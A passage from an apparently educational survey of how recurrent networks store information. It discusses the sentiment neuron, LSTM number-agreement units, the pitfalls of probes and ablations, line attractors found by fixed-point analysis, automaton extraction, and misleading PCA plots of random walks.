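The paper also prints six reviews, chosen at random from 100 "high contrast" ones and coloured by the unit's value, from red for negative to green for positive. The value therefore varies more in these reviews than it would in typical ones. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), points out large shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses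 no opinion. This suggests that the unit responds to more than emotional words, at least in this sentence.

For the intervention, Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step and had the network generate reviews. With the unit at 1, the reviews praised trousers and a hammock, and with the unit at −1, they complained about a blank package and broken products. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The evidence consists of printed samples that independent readers did not rate, but the samples clearly show that the network's output depends on this unit.

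### What the other 4,095 units hold

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) used the published weights of the same network to test how much the classifier depends on the sentiment unit. They trained the classifier on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

| Texts | All units | Sentiment unit left out | Sentiment unit alone |
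|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.5% |
| Short film reviews | 87.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Product reviews | 91.4% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| IMDB reviews | 92.3% | 91.8% | 91.5% |

Donnelly and Roegiest found that leaving out the sentiment unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. They then drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units and trained a classifier on each, and most of these beat the sentiment unit on the Treebank. Many weakly informative units can together predict better than one strong unit, so this comparison alone would not show that any other unit is as informative. But some single units came close to the sentiment unit's accuracy. When they retrained the language model from scratch, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, with its sign reversed.

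The final state also depended heavily on the end of the text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Treebank cut the accuracy of a classifier using that state from 92% to 52%, while one using the average state over the whole sentence still scored 89%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word hardly mattered, but ten reduced accuracy to 50%. These classifiers used all the units, so the test doesn't isolate the sentiment unit. The results do fit Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as an estimate of local sentiment, which differs from a memory of the reviewer's verdict.

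This re-analysis removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, after the language model had finished reading. During the reading, the unit was still active and fed into the gates of all the other units at each step, so they may have got some of their sentiment information from it. The result therefore shows only that a classifier can do without the unit. Neither paper reports a test of whether the language model can, which would require holding the unit at a neutral value while the model reads and measuring how much worse it predicts the next character.

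The two papers are therefore compatible on most points. The unit tracks sentiment and affects the text the network generates, and the rest of the state holds much of the same information. In transformers, too, researchers have looked for sentiment in a direction instead of a unit. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction in GPT-2 small. Many neurons contribute to it, including one that seems to respond to "however" after something negative.

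### Two units that carry grammatical number

Grammatical number is easier to test than sentiment because there is a right answer. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", not with the nearer noun, "car". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a network that Gulordava and colleagues had published in 2018. It has two layers of 650 units each and learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The network passes the test on this sentence if, after reading "the boys near the car", it gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets".

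They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test with 600 sentences per condition. Two units, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives accuracy on sentences like the one above, with a dash where zeroing the unit lowered accuracy by less than ten points.

| Subject and nearer noun | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy, car | 99.2% | – | – |
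| boy, cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| boys, car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| boys, cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Removing unit 776 affected only plural subjects, and removing unit 988 affected only singular ones. Removing any other unit did not consistently lower accuracy to about 50% on the difficult sentences. Removing 776 or 988 did little harm when the verb directly followed the subject. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect, so an experiment on natural text alone would have missed it.

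In the traces, the plural unit's input gate opens at "boys" and the cell takes on a negative value. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so "car" cannot overwrite the value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's weights to the output layer raise the scores of plural verbs relative to singular ones. The singular unit does the same for singular subjects. Unlike in the ideal case, the input gate is still partly open one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

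To find what keeps the gates in position until the verb arrives, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict from the hidden state how many phrases are still open at each word, then looked at the units with the largest weights. The activity of one of these, unit 1150, rises between a subject and its verb and drops immediately after that verb, even when another verb comes in between. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive, and its connections to their input gates are exceptionally negative. While active, unit 1150 therefore pushes the number units to keep their stored values and block new input.

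This is stronger evidence than a matching trace, because the weights give one unit a path to control the others. The ablation evidence for unit 1150 is weaker. In most of the conditions with an intervening noun, removing all the units with large weights together lowered accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size. But removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, whereas removing 776 or 988 did, so other units probably help control the gates.

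### A prediction about nested sentences

If only a few units carry number over long distances, the network should have trouble keeping track of the number of two distant subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to keep the number of "boy" until "knows" and the number of "farmer" until "watches". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, predicted that the number unit would keep the number of the outer subject ("boy") and that the network would make errors on the inner verb ("watches").

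They tested this on an Italian network of the same design, and the prediction held. When the two subjects differed in number, the network did better than chance on the outer verb and worse than chance on the inner one. A network that had lost the inner subject's number would have been right about half the time, so the below-chance result suggests that this one applied the outer subject's number to the inner verb. When the inner verb directly followed its subject, accuracy was above chance. When one clause ended before the next began, the network made almost no mistakes. There, the number unit returns to about zero after the first verb and then stores the second subject's number. In a parallel experiment, 61 students also made more errors on the inner verb, but stayed slightly above chance.

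In the same paper, Lakretz and colleagues trained 19 more Italian networks. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had gates and a cell state that behaved like those of the English number units. However, removing a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the 20. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, an average of two units had to be removed to reach chance. Results for grammatical gender were similar, with accuracy near chance after the removal of three units. Sukumaran (2025) has since used single-unit ablation to study gender in LSTMs. The reliance on a few units therefore recurs, but without a consistent division into one singular and one plural unit, since the most important unit in seven of the Italian networks stored both numbers, with opposite signs.

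A unit can also store the grammatical number of several nouns at once. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained small LSTMs on an artificial language with deeply nested sentences. In one network, a single unit stored the numbers of three nouns, with older nouns making smaller differences to its value. This resembles the onion representations in small GRUs that repeat sequences. Removing the unit reduced accuracy to about chance or below on the middle and outer verbs when their subjects were singular. The encoding failed when there were twelve filler words between the nouns and verbs instead of two, because the unit's values for different outer subjects were no longer well separated.

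### Probes trained at one step and tested at another

Let $A(s,t)$ be the accuracy of a probe trained on the states at step $s$ and tested on the states at step $t$. If $A(t,t)$ is high for every $t$, the information is available at every step. If $A(s,t)$ is low even though $A(t,t)$ is high, the probe from step $s$ does not fit the way the state holds the information at step $t$. The delay line is the extreme case, because each input moves to a different unit at the next step.

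Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, filled in this table of accuracies for the same English network. They used sentences with five words between subject and verb, including a noun of the opposite number three steps after the subject. When the network got the verb right, probes trained at any of the five steps in between worked well at the others. Probes trained at the subject or the verb generalised poorly. They infer that the network represents number in at least two ways, a short-lived "surface" form around the subject and a more stable "deep" form afterwards.

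Two simpler effects could contribute to the drop. At the subject, the state contains fresh information about the noun itself, so a probe can do well by recognising "boys" and similar words. A probe can also fail when the code stays the same but its baseline shifts. Suppose a unit is at 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and later words raise both values by 2. A probe with its cut-off at 0 then classifies every subject as plural and scores 50%, although the unit still separates singular from plural perfectly.

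Lakretz and colleagues avoided this second problem by using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen plural case gets a higher plural score than a randomly chosen singular case. A shift common to all cases doesn't affect the AUC. They trained a probe at the subject and applied it to later steps, using only sentences whose second noun had the opposite number. For the cells of the two number units, the AUC stayed high until the verb. For the rest of the network, it fell to zero around the second noun.

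An AUC of zero means the probe is always wrong, whereas guessing would give 0.5, so the information is still there. The other units had switched to the number of the latest noun, which in these sentences is always the opposite of the subject's. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these and call them short-range units. They are enough for "the boy greets" but misleading in "the boy near the cars greets". The same reasoning applies to the sentences that the network got wrong in the experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues. Probe accuracy on this two-way question fell well below 50% after the intervening noun, which suggests that the state held the wrong noun's number, although they describe the result as a complete loss of information.

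In the sentences with errors, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the misleading noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore tried to repair the state at that point. They paused the network after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and moved the hidden and cell states slightly in the direction that would reduce the probe's error. For a logistic probe with weights $w$, this correction is

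$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,w$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\hat{y}$ is the probe's prediction and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

Accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on a test of only 41 sentences, from 32 correct answers to 35. A set of 369 sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the originals, gives better evidence. Accuracy there rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or 18 more correct answers. The increase shows that the probe had found a direction that affects the verb several words later, which high probe accuracy alone could not establish. Because the correction used the right answer, the increase is not evidence that the network can learn to do better.

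### Tracking a feature and mattering to the output

Tracking and importance are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes for any unit and feature.

| | Removing the unit changes the output | Removing the unit changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Its trace follows the feature** | The network probably uses the unit to carry the feature, as with the plural unit. | Other units hold the same information, as with a single short-range number unit, or the network ignores the unit. |
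| **Its trace does not follow the feature** | The unit may support the computation without storing the feature, or removing it may have caused other damage. | The unit probably plays little part in this task, though it may matter in another. |

A unit with a flat trace can be essential. Suppose a unit stays at 1 and sets another cell's forget gate to σ(3) ≈ 0.95. The other cell then keeps 78% of its contents over five steps. If ablation sets the flat unit to zero, the gate falls to σ(0) = 0.5 and the cell keeps only 3%. The ablation shows that the unit matters, but not that it stores the information the cell lost.

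Whether a trace "follows the feature" also depends on how the feature is labeled. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a "horse racing" neuron that responded to racing in general when tested on newly written examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) checks both activation and effect for features of a language model. One feature, labeled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", activates around such words, and forcing it to a high value turned a happy holiday story into one full of regret.

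Most units probably fall in the bottom right of the table. Xin, Lin and Yu found in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* that dropping an arbitrary unit from an LSTM hardly changes its overall accuracy at predicting labels, but dropping units that specialise in one label clearly reduces accuracy on that label.

### How an ablation can mislead

Redundancy can make important units look unimportant. Suppose ten units each add 1 to the score of the plural verb, and the singular verb has a score of 5. Removing one unit leaves 9 against 5, so the network still chooses the plural. Removing six leaves 4 against 5, so it chooses the singular. The short-range number units behave much like this: removing any single unit did not harm the easy sentences, but removing all ten together did significantly more harm than removing random groups of ten.

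Measuring probabilities instead of accuracy helps a little. In the example, removing one unit lowers the plural verb's share of the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, which would not change the accuracy. Removing groups of units helps more, but a network with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs and far too many larger groups to test them all. For the Italian networks, Lakretz and colleagues ranked the units by how much harm it did to remove each one alone, then removed the top few together. This shortcut would miss two units that back each other up perfectly, because removing either one alone does no harm and both would rank at the bottom.

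Ablation can also put the network in a state that rarely or never occurs in normal reading. The top unit of the published Italian network is positive between a plural subject and its verb, negative between a singular subject and its verb, and near zero only when it is not carrying a subject's number. If the unit is set to zero in the middle of a clause, the rest of the state still indicates a subject whose verb has not yet appeared, while the number unit indicates no such subject. Any errors that follow could come from the missing number or from this unusual combination. The sentiment unit raises a similar problem. Its value rises and falls in real reviews, so a review generated with the unit fixed at 1 may exaggerate its normal influence. An interchange intervention keeps a unit's value in its normal range by taking it from a matching sentence, such as one with "boy" instead of "boys", and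 the predicted verb should then change from plural to singular.

The English network favors singular verbs by default, so zero does not mean "no preference". In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) divided the network's verb scores into contributions from particular words and from the constant offsets in the gates. When they kept only the offsets' contribution, the singular verb almost always scored higher. The network was then right on 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars" and on none like "the boys near the car". Frequency alone does not explain this, because the plural verb forms in the test were over five times as common in the training text.

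With a default like this, removing a memory affects singular and plural sentences differently. The Italian networks also defaulted to the singular, and removing several units reduced their accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun to about 10%. The default probably also explains why removing the top unit of the published Italian network cut accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects but only from 98% to 95% for singular ones. That unit stores both numbers, but the ablation alone would suggest that it stores only the plural.

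### How a probe can mislead

A probe can also mislead by finding information that the network doesn't use. In the extreme case, a unit perfectly encodes the subject's grammatical number, but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe that reads this unit scores 100%, yet removing the unit doesn't change the network's output. The risk is greater with more flexible probes because they can compute the property themselves.

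Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, distinguish spurious encodings, which a probe can read but the model may not use, from functional encodings, which the model relies on. To find functional ones, they choose a task that requires grammatical number. They train a linear probe for number, remove the direction it finds from the state, and repeat until no linear probe can recover number. Then they check whether the model can still do the task. If it can, it was not relying on the removed directions.

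They applied this to BERT, a transformer, and found that it uses a linear encoding of number to choose the verb, with separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. A probe trained on nouns would therefore find a direction that matters at the noun, but removing that direction at the verb could leave agreement intact.

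## Sentiment classifiers whose state moves along a line

In the networks above, a few units held most of the information about grammatical number. When a network spreads a memory over many units, a projection plot of the whole state can show more than traces of single units do.

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network to predict the next word of simple sentences and grouped its hidden states by similarity. The groups separated nouns from verbs and living things from objects, though nothing in the input marked these classes. A year later he plotted the state's path through whole sentences along principal components, using components 1 and 3 in one plot and components 1 and 11 in another. Component 11 covers little of the variation between states, so a plot of the first two components would probably have missed the difference he wanted to show.

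A path shows where the state went during one sentence, but not where it would have gone after a different word or whether it would have stayed in place without further input.

### Finding the states that barely move

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to answer such questions from the network's own equations. Suppose the input $x$ stays constant while the network keeps running. The state may settle at a fixed point, which is a state that the update $F$ leaves unchanged. To find fixed points, one minimises

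$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

The quantity $q$ is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step, so it is zero at a fixed point. Gradient descent minimizes $q$ by adjusting $h$ while the weights stay fixed. Each search finds at most one point, so researchers start thousands of searches from states that the network visits in normal use. Some searches end at slow points, where $q$ is tiny but not zero. For an LSTM, $h$ has to include the cell state, because the hidden state alone does not determine the next step.

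A single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has three fixed points: 0, 0.958 and −0.958. Close to 0, each step doubles the unit's distance from the fixed point. Close to either of the others, each step shrinks the distance to 17% of what it was. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting value. Minimising $q$ can find all three fixed points, whereas running the network would find the two stable ones but miss the unstable one at 0, which separates the two memories.

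### From eigenvalues to memory lengths

With many units, the factors of 2 and 0.17 become a matrix. Near a fixed point $h^*$, and with zero as the constant input, the network behaves approximately like a linear one:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\, \Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t$$

Here $\Delta h_t$ is the state's displacement from $h^*$. The matrix $J_{\text{rec}}$ holds the sensitivity of each new unit to each old one, and $J_{\text{inp}}$ holds the sensitivity of each unit to the input. As in the linear delay networks, each past input now adds its own term to the state. An input $x$ from $k$ steps ago contributes

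$$J_{\text{rec}}^{\,k}\, J_{\text{inp}}\, x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\big(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}}\, x\big)$$

Each term of the sum is one mode of the network. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ measures how much of the input enters the mode, the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction that stores it, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ sets how fast it fades. An eigenvalue converts to a memory length by

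$$\tau_a = -\frac{1}{\ln |\lambda_a|}$$

which is the number of steps until about 37% is left. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 9.5 steps and one of 0.99 gives 99.5. If the absolute value is above 1, the displacement grows and the fixed point is unstable.

These memory lengths apply only to differences between states near the same fixed point. In the single-unit example, an eigenvalue of 0.17 gives a memory of about half a step, but the unit keeps its bit forever because the bit depends on which fixed point the state is near.

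### A running total of opinion

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this method to networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain tanh networks and a simpler gated design on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

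The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in its states over 1,000 test reviews, whereas an untrained LSTM's states spread over many more dimensions. In the projection plot, the state starts near the middle and moves step by step towards one end for favourable reviews and the other end for unfavourable ones. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" move it in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly move it.

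This looks like a running total, which must also hold its value between opinion words, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points with zero input. They found about 500, counting any state with $q$ below $10^{-8}$ (their $q$ averages over units instead of halving the sum). The points lay close to a single curve, whose main direction matched the readout weights. Such a curve is called a line attractor. A state that leaves the line returns to it, but a state on the line stays where it is, so the position along the line can store a number.

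The eigenvalues fit this description. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest faded faster. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest mode still holds about 84% of what the first word contributed to it, and the next two each hold about 17%.

For each word, they calculated $\ell_1^\top J_{\text{inp}}\, x$, the part of its effect that enters the slowest mode. Positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The direction that stores these values, $r_1$, ran along the line. They conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mostly count positive and negative words. A bag-of-words model does this explicitly, adding up one weight per word and ignoring order. It scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB it beat all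 four kinds of network.

The linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state well, with an error of about 10%. Over a whole review these errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so linear models are capable of the task. The approximation fails over many steps because a long memory depends on tiny differences in the eigenvalues. If the true eigenvalue is 1 and the estimate is 0.99, the approximation loses 83% of the first word's contribution over 175 words.

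The line appeared in every combination of network and dataset, although the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not intervene on the state, but the case that the networks use the line is still fairly strong. The output is a weighted sum of the state, and the line runs along those weights, so moving the state along the line has to change the prediction.

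The sentiment unit of Radford and colleagues would be a special case where the line lies along one unit's axis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise treating the choice between units, groups of units and paths as a hypothesis to test, rather than basing it on the method used.

### How "not" changes the next word

The gated networks use word order, unlike a running total, which cannot distinguish "not bad, good" from "not good, bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review, and accuracy fell by about 4%, to roughly the level of the bag-of-words model.

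They found that "not" and "extremely" push the state sideways, off the line, where the network responds differently to the next word. A simplified version of their account needs two numbers, the running total $s$ and the sideways displacement $m$:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + v_t\,(1 + m_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = 0.68\, m_{t-1} + u_t$$

Let $v_t$ be 1 for "good" and 0 for neutral words, and let $u_t$ be −2 for "not", 1 for "extremely" and 0 for everything else. Then "good" adds 1 to the total, "extremely good" adds 2 and "not good" subtracts 1. The negation weakens as the displacement fades. "Not the good" subtracts only 0.36, and with a second neutral word between "not" and "good", the phrase adds 0.08.

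Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for such context words in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J_{\text{inp}}$, the network's sensitivity to the following word. Most words changed it very little, but "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot, as did some less obvious words, such as "zero" (as in "zero stars"), "two" and "poisoning". The states that followed these words lay almost in a plane, with negations on one side and intensifiers on the other. Displacements in the plane faded with average decay lengths of 2.6 and 4.3 words along its two main directions, and the state returned to the line after five to ten words.

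The earlier projection plots did not show this plane because it lies outside the top two principal components. Like Elman's eleventh component, it accounts for little variance but matters to the computation.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo intervened on the network by removing, at every step, the part of the state that lay in the three main directions used by context words. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did when they shuffled the words, while removing three random directions made almost no difference. In example sentences, the network still added up opinion words but no longer responded to "not".

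The GRU also gives extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. Its learned starting state lies off the line and acts like the word "extremely". Removing that displacement caused 68 more errors on the test set, or 0.17%. A word's effect on the output starts large and takes about 50 words to settle, so the last words of a review count for more. Adding 50 blank inputs after each review removed this extra weight and caused 20 more errors.

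Adding the mechanism to the bag-of-words model provides a further check. Giving each of 400 context words a strength and a rate of decay raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 94.76%, about halfway to the GRU's 95.84%. Adding extra weights for words in context and for the beginning and end of the review raised it to 95.63%. This second step adds hundreds of thousands of weights, so the first is cleaner evidence for the mechanism.

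### Triangles, planes and squares

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, extended the analysis to more than two classes. With three classes, such as "sports", "business" and "science", two running totals are enough, because the probabilities depend only on two differences between the three scores. For example, the scores (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give the same probabilities.

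In networks trained on three classes, the hidden states and the slow points filled a flat triangle, with one class at each corner. The word "football" moved the state towards the "sports" corner from anywhere in the triangle. With four classes, the shape was a tetrahedron. On artificial texts with up to ten classes, the states occupied $N-1$ dimensions for $N$ classes.

The networks trained on star ratings used a plane, even though the ratings seem to lie on a single scale. The plane's two directions corresponded roughly to how favourable a word is and how strong it is, so one "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". When a text could have either, both or neither of two emotion labels, the network had to keep two independent totals, and the slow points in an artificial version of the task formed a square. Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from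 the training texts alone, by counting how often each word occurred in each class and checking how many independent patterns the counts contained.

The rule does not always hold. A strong penalty on large weights during training reduced the number of dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* also found fewer than the six dimensions the rule predicts for networks that sort short voice commands into seven intents. GRUs and plain networks of one size used four, and LSTMs used five.

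Searches from more than 25,000 starting states found only a few isolated slow points in those networks too, not a continuous sheet. A GRU with 16 units had three stable points and four unstable ones, although its final states formed seven clear clusters. The network probably doesn't need a stable point for each class because it gives its answer right after the last word, before its state has settled.

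On a second dataset, where almost 74% of the examples belonged to one intent, the final states for the rare intents crowded into a single region. The network was right 93.7% of the time overall but failed completely on "meal", which had six training examples. The plot of final states helps explain this failure, which is not visible in the overall accuracy.

### Reading the state as an automaton

If the state keeps returning to a few separate places, a list of those places and the moves between them may describe the network better than a line. Such a list is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for which state follows each symbol. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland showed in *Graded State Machines* (1991) that an Elman network trained on strings from such a machine can learn to recognise them perfectly.

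A year later, Giles and colleagues extracted automata from trained networks. Barez and colleagues count this work among the forerunners of today's research on circuits in language models. The procedure divides each unit's range into a few intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. Starting from the initial state, it feeds in every possible symbol, records which box the state enters, and repeats this for each new box. It then merges boxes that lead to the same answers for every continuation.

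A network that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s should have states that form two groups, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state in its group and a 1 moves it to the other. A fixed-point search with the input held at 1 misses both groups, because the state alternates between them and never settles.

Dividing every unit into intervals becomes impractical in large networks, since even two intervals for each of 50 units give about $10^{15}$ boxes. Later methods instead cluster the states that the network visits. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a learning algorithm that proposes an automaton, compares its outputs with the network's, and refines the grouping of states when the outputs differ.

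An automaton fits best when the inputs are discrete symbols and the states form separate clumps, and it fits a running total poorly. If the sentiment line is cut into 20 segments, a mildly positive word may or may not move the state into the next segment, depending on where in the segment it started. The current segment and the word therefore don't always determine the next segment. Finer segments delay this problem but don't remove it. The language $a^n b^n$ requires counting with no upper limit, so no finite automaton can describe it completely, although one can match the network on strings up to a given length.

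### What the fixed-point method needs

The calculations require the network's weights. Neuroscientists have only recordings of brain activity, so they fit a network to the recordings and analyse that network, as *JEDI* (2026) does for motor cortex. Any fixed points they find belong to the fitted network, and whether the brain has them too depends on how good the fit is.

The method also needs a sensible constant input. For the sentiment networks, zero was an easy choice because the average word vector is almost zero, and using the average instead did not change the results. The choice matters more when an input lasts for many steps. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed a well-known network of 100 units that receives two signals and a cue, and must report whether the signal selected by the cue is positive or negative.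 The original analysis had described a line attractor. Marraffa and colleagues found that with the signals off, the supposed line was a slow path into a stable fixed point. With the signals on, the path had two stable points, one for each answer, with an unstable point between them that moved when the signal changed. In this account, the input both pushes the state along and changes where it can come to rest.

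They also criticise the thresholds that researchers use to decide which points are slow enough to count. For example, a single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$ has only one fixed point, at 0. But with a threshold of $10^{-8}$ for $q$, every value between −0.075 and 0.075 counts as a fixed point, and a plot would show a short line attractor. With a threshold of $10^{-15}$, the line shrinks to between −0.005 and 0.005. *JEDI* used $10^{-15}$ for one task and $10^{-9}$ for the brain recordings. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, so their line is less likely to be such an artefact.

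For a short task, it may not matter whether the state drifts slowly or stays fixed. The unit above would drift only from 0.075 to 0.058 over a review of 175 words. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to remember two numbers and add them. Some of these networks were simple enough to reduce to one exact equation, which showed that a nearly flat stretch was enough to solve the task, even though the state still drifted slightly along it. In a network of the same size without that simplification, the slow points rearranged within a few rounds of training, just before accuracy jumped.

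It is less clear how far the results carry over from one network to another. According to the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task have different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. The intent networks are a counterexample, since their number of fixed points changed with the type and size of the network. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) reports another counterexample, in models trained to store two or three bits. With enough capacity, about 90% or more of the models had exactly the right number of stable points. But the full reference arrangement also includes the unstable points between them, and the models reproduced only about two-thirds of it for two bits and less than half for three.

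Stability alone is weak evidence of learning. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies the method to the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent model that processes an image over many internal steps. Its fixed point moves at each step, and the state follows one step behind. Every fixed point was stable, but so were those of an untrained copy, whose largest eigenvalue was typically 0.05. The architecture alone can therefore make small disturbances fade. In the sentiment networks, the better evidence of learning is that a few eigenvalues are close to 1 and their eigenvectors align with the word inputs and the readout.

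## Trajectory plots that mislead

For the sentiment networks, a projection plot showed what looked like a line, and the fixed-point search confirmed it. But a path in two or three dimensions can have a striking shape even when the network isn't performing any particular computation, and networks that store information in different ways can produce nearly identical plots.

### An arc from a random walk

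Most projection plots use PCA. The method subtracts the average state, then finds the direction along which the states vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones that captures the most remaining variance. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain this in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on PCA's pitfalls. Researchers usually report the share of total variance that the plotted components cover, and a high share seems to show that the network's activity is simple.

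Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated the shares for a path with no structure at all. They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors, including hidden states. The path is a random walk,

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

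where the steps $\xi_t$ are independent, average to zero and have an average squared length of 1. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost at right angles to one another. The inner product of two states then simply counts the steps they share:

$$h_s^\top h_t \approx \min(s, t)$$

These inner products are all PCA needs. Let $u_t$ be the path's position along one component at step $t$. After subtraction of the mean, the list of these positions is an eigenvector of the matrix of inner products, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along that component. For the matrix above, this means

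$$\lambda\,(u_{t+1} - 2u_t + u_{t-1}) = -u_t$$

The bend in the curve at each step is therefore a negative multiple of its height, which is true of sines and cosines. Subtracting the mean also forces the curve to be level at both ends. For a walk of $n$ steps, that leaves

$$u_t \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\,[1 - \cos(\pi k / n)]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

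with $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ takes a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

In theory, the first principal component of a long random walk in a high-dimensional space explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Twelve components explain about 95%, however many dimensions the space has. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, with every direction equally likely, the shares closely matched these predictions.

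The first coordinate is the cosine of an angle that runs from 0 to 180 degrees, and the second is the cosine of twice that angle. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, so a long random walk always turns at its midpoint. If the path came from a network reading a text, it would look as if the state had left one region, turned around halfway through and arrived in another, and someone might look for the word that caused the turn. A simple check is to drop the second half of the states and repeat the PCA. If the turn moves to the middle of the shortened path, the word at the original turn probably had nothing to do with it.

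Other pairs of components give curves with more loops. Ten components form 45 pairs, so picking the most striking plot carries the same risk as choosing cells by eye.

Every step of a random walk has a lasting effect on its position, whereas the effect of an input on most hidden states fades. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a leaky walk, $h_t = (1-\alpha)h_{t-1} + \xi_t$, which is equivalent to a simple linear network with random inputs. It behaves like an ordinary random walk for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps and then stays at a nearly constant distance from the origin. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the random-walk phase lasts about five steps, and the tidy curves were unrecognisable in a run of 1,000 steps. With $\alpha = 0.001$, it lasts about 500 steps, which is longer than most reviews. A network with a long memory could therefore produce the arc from a text of unrelated words.

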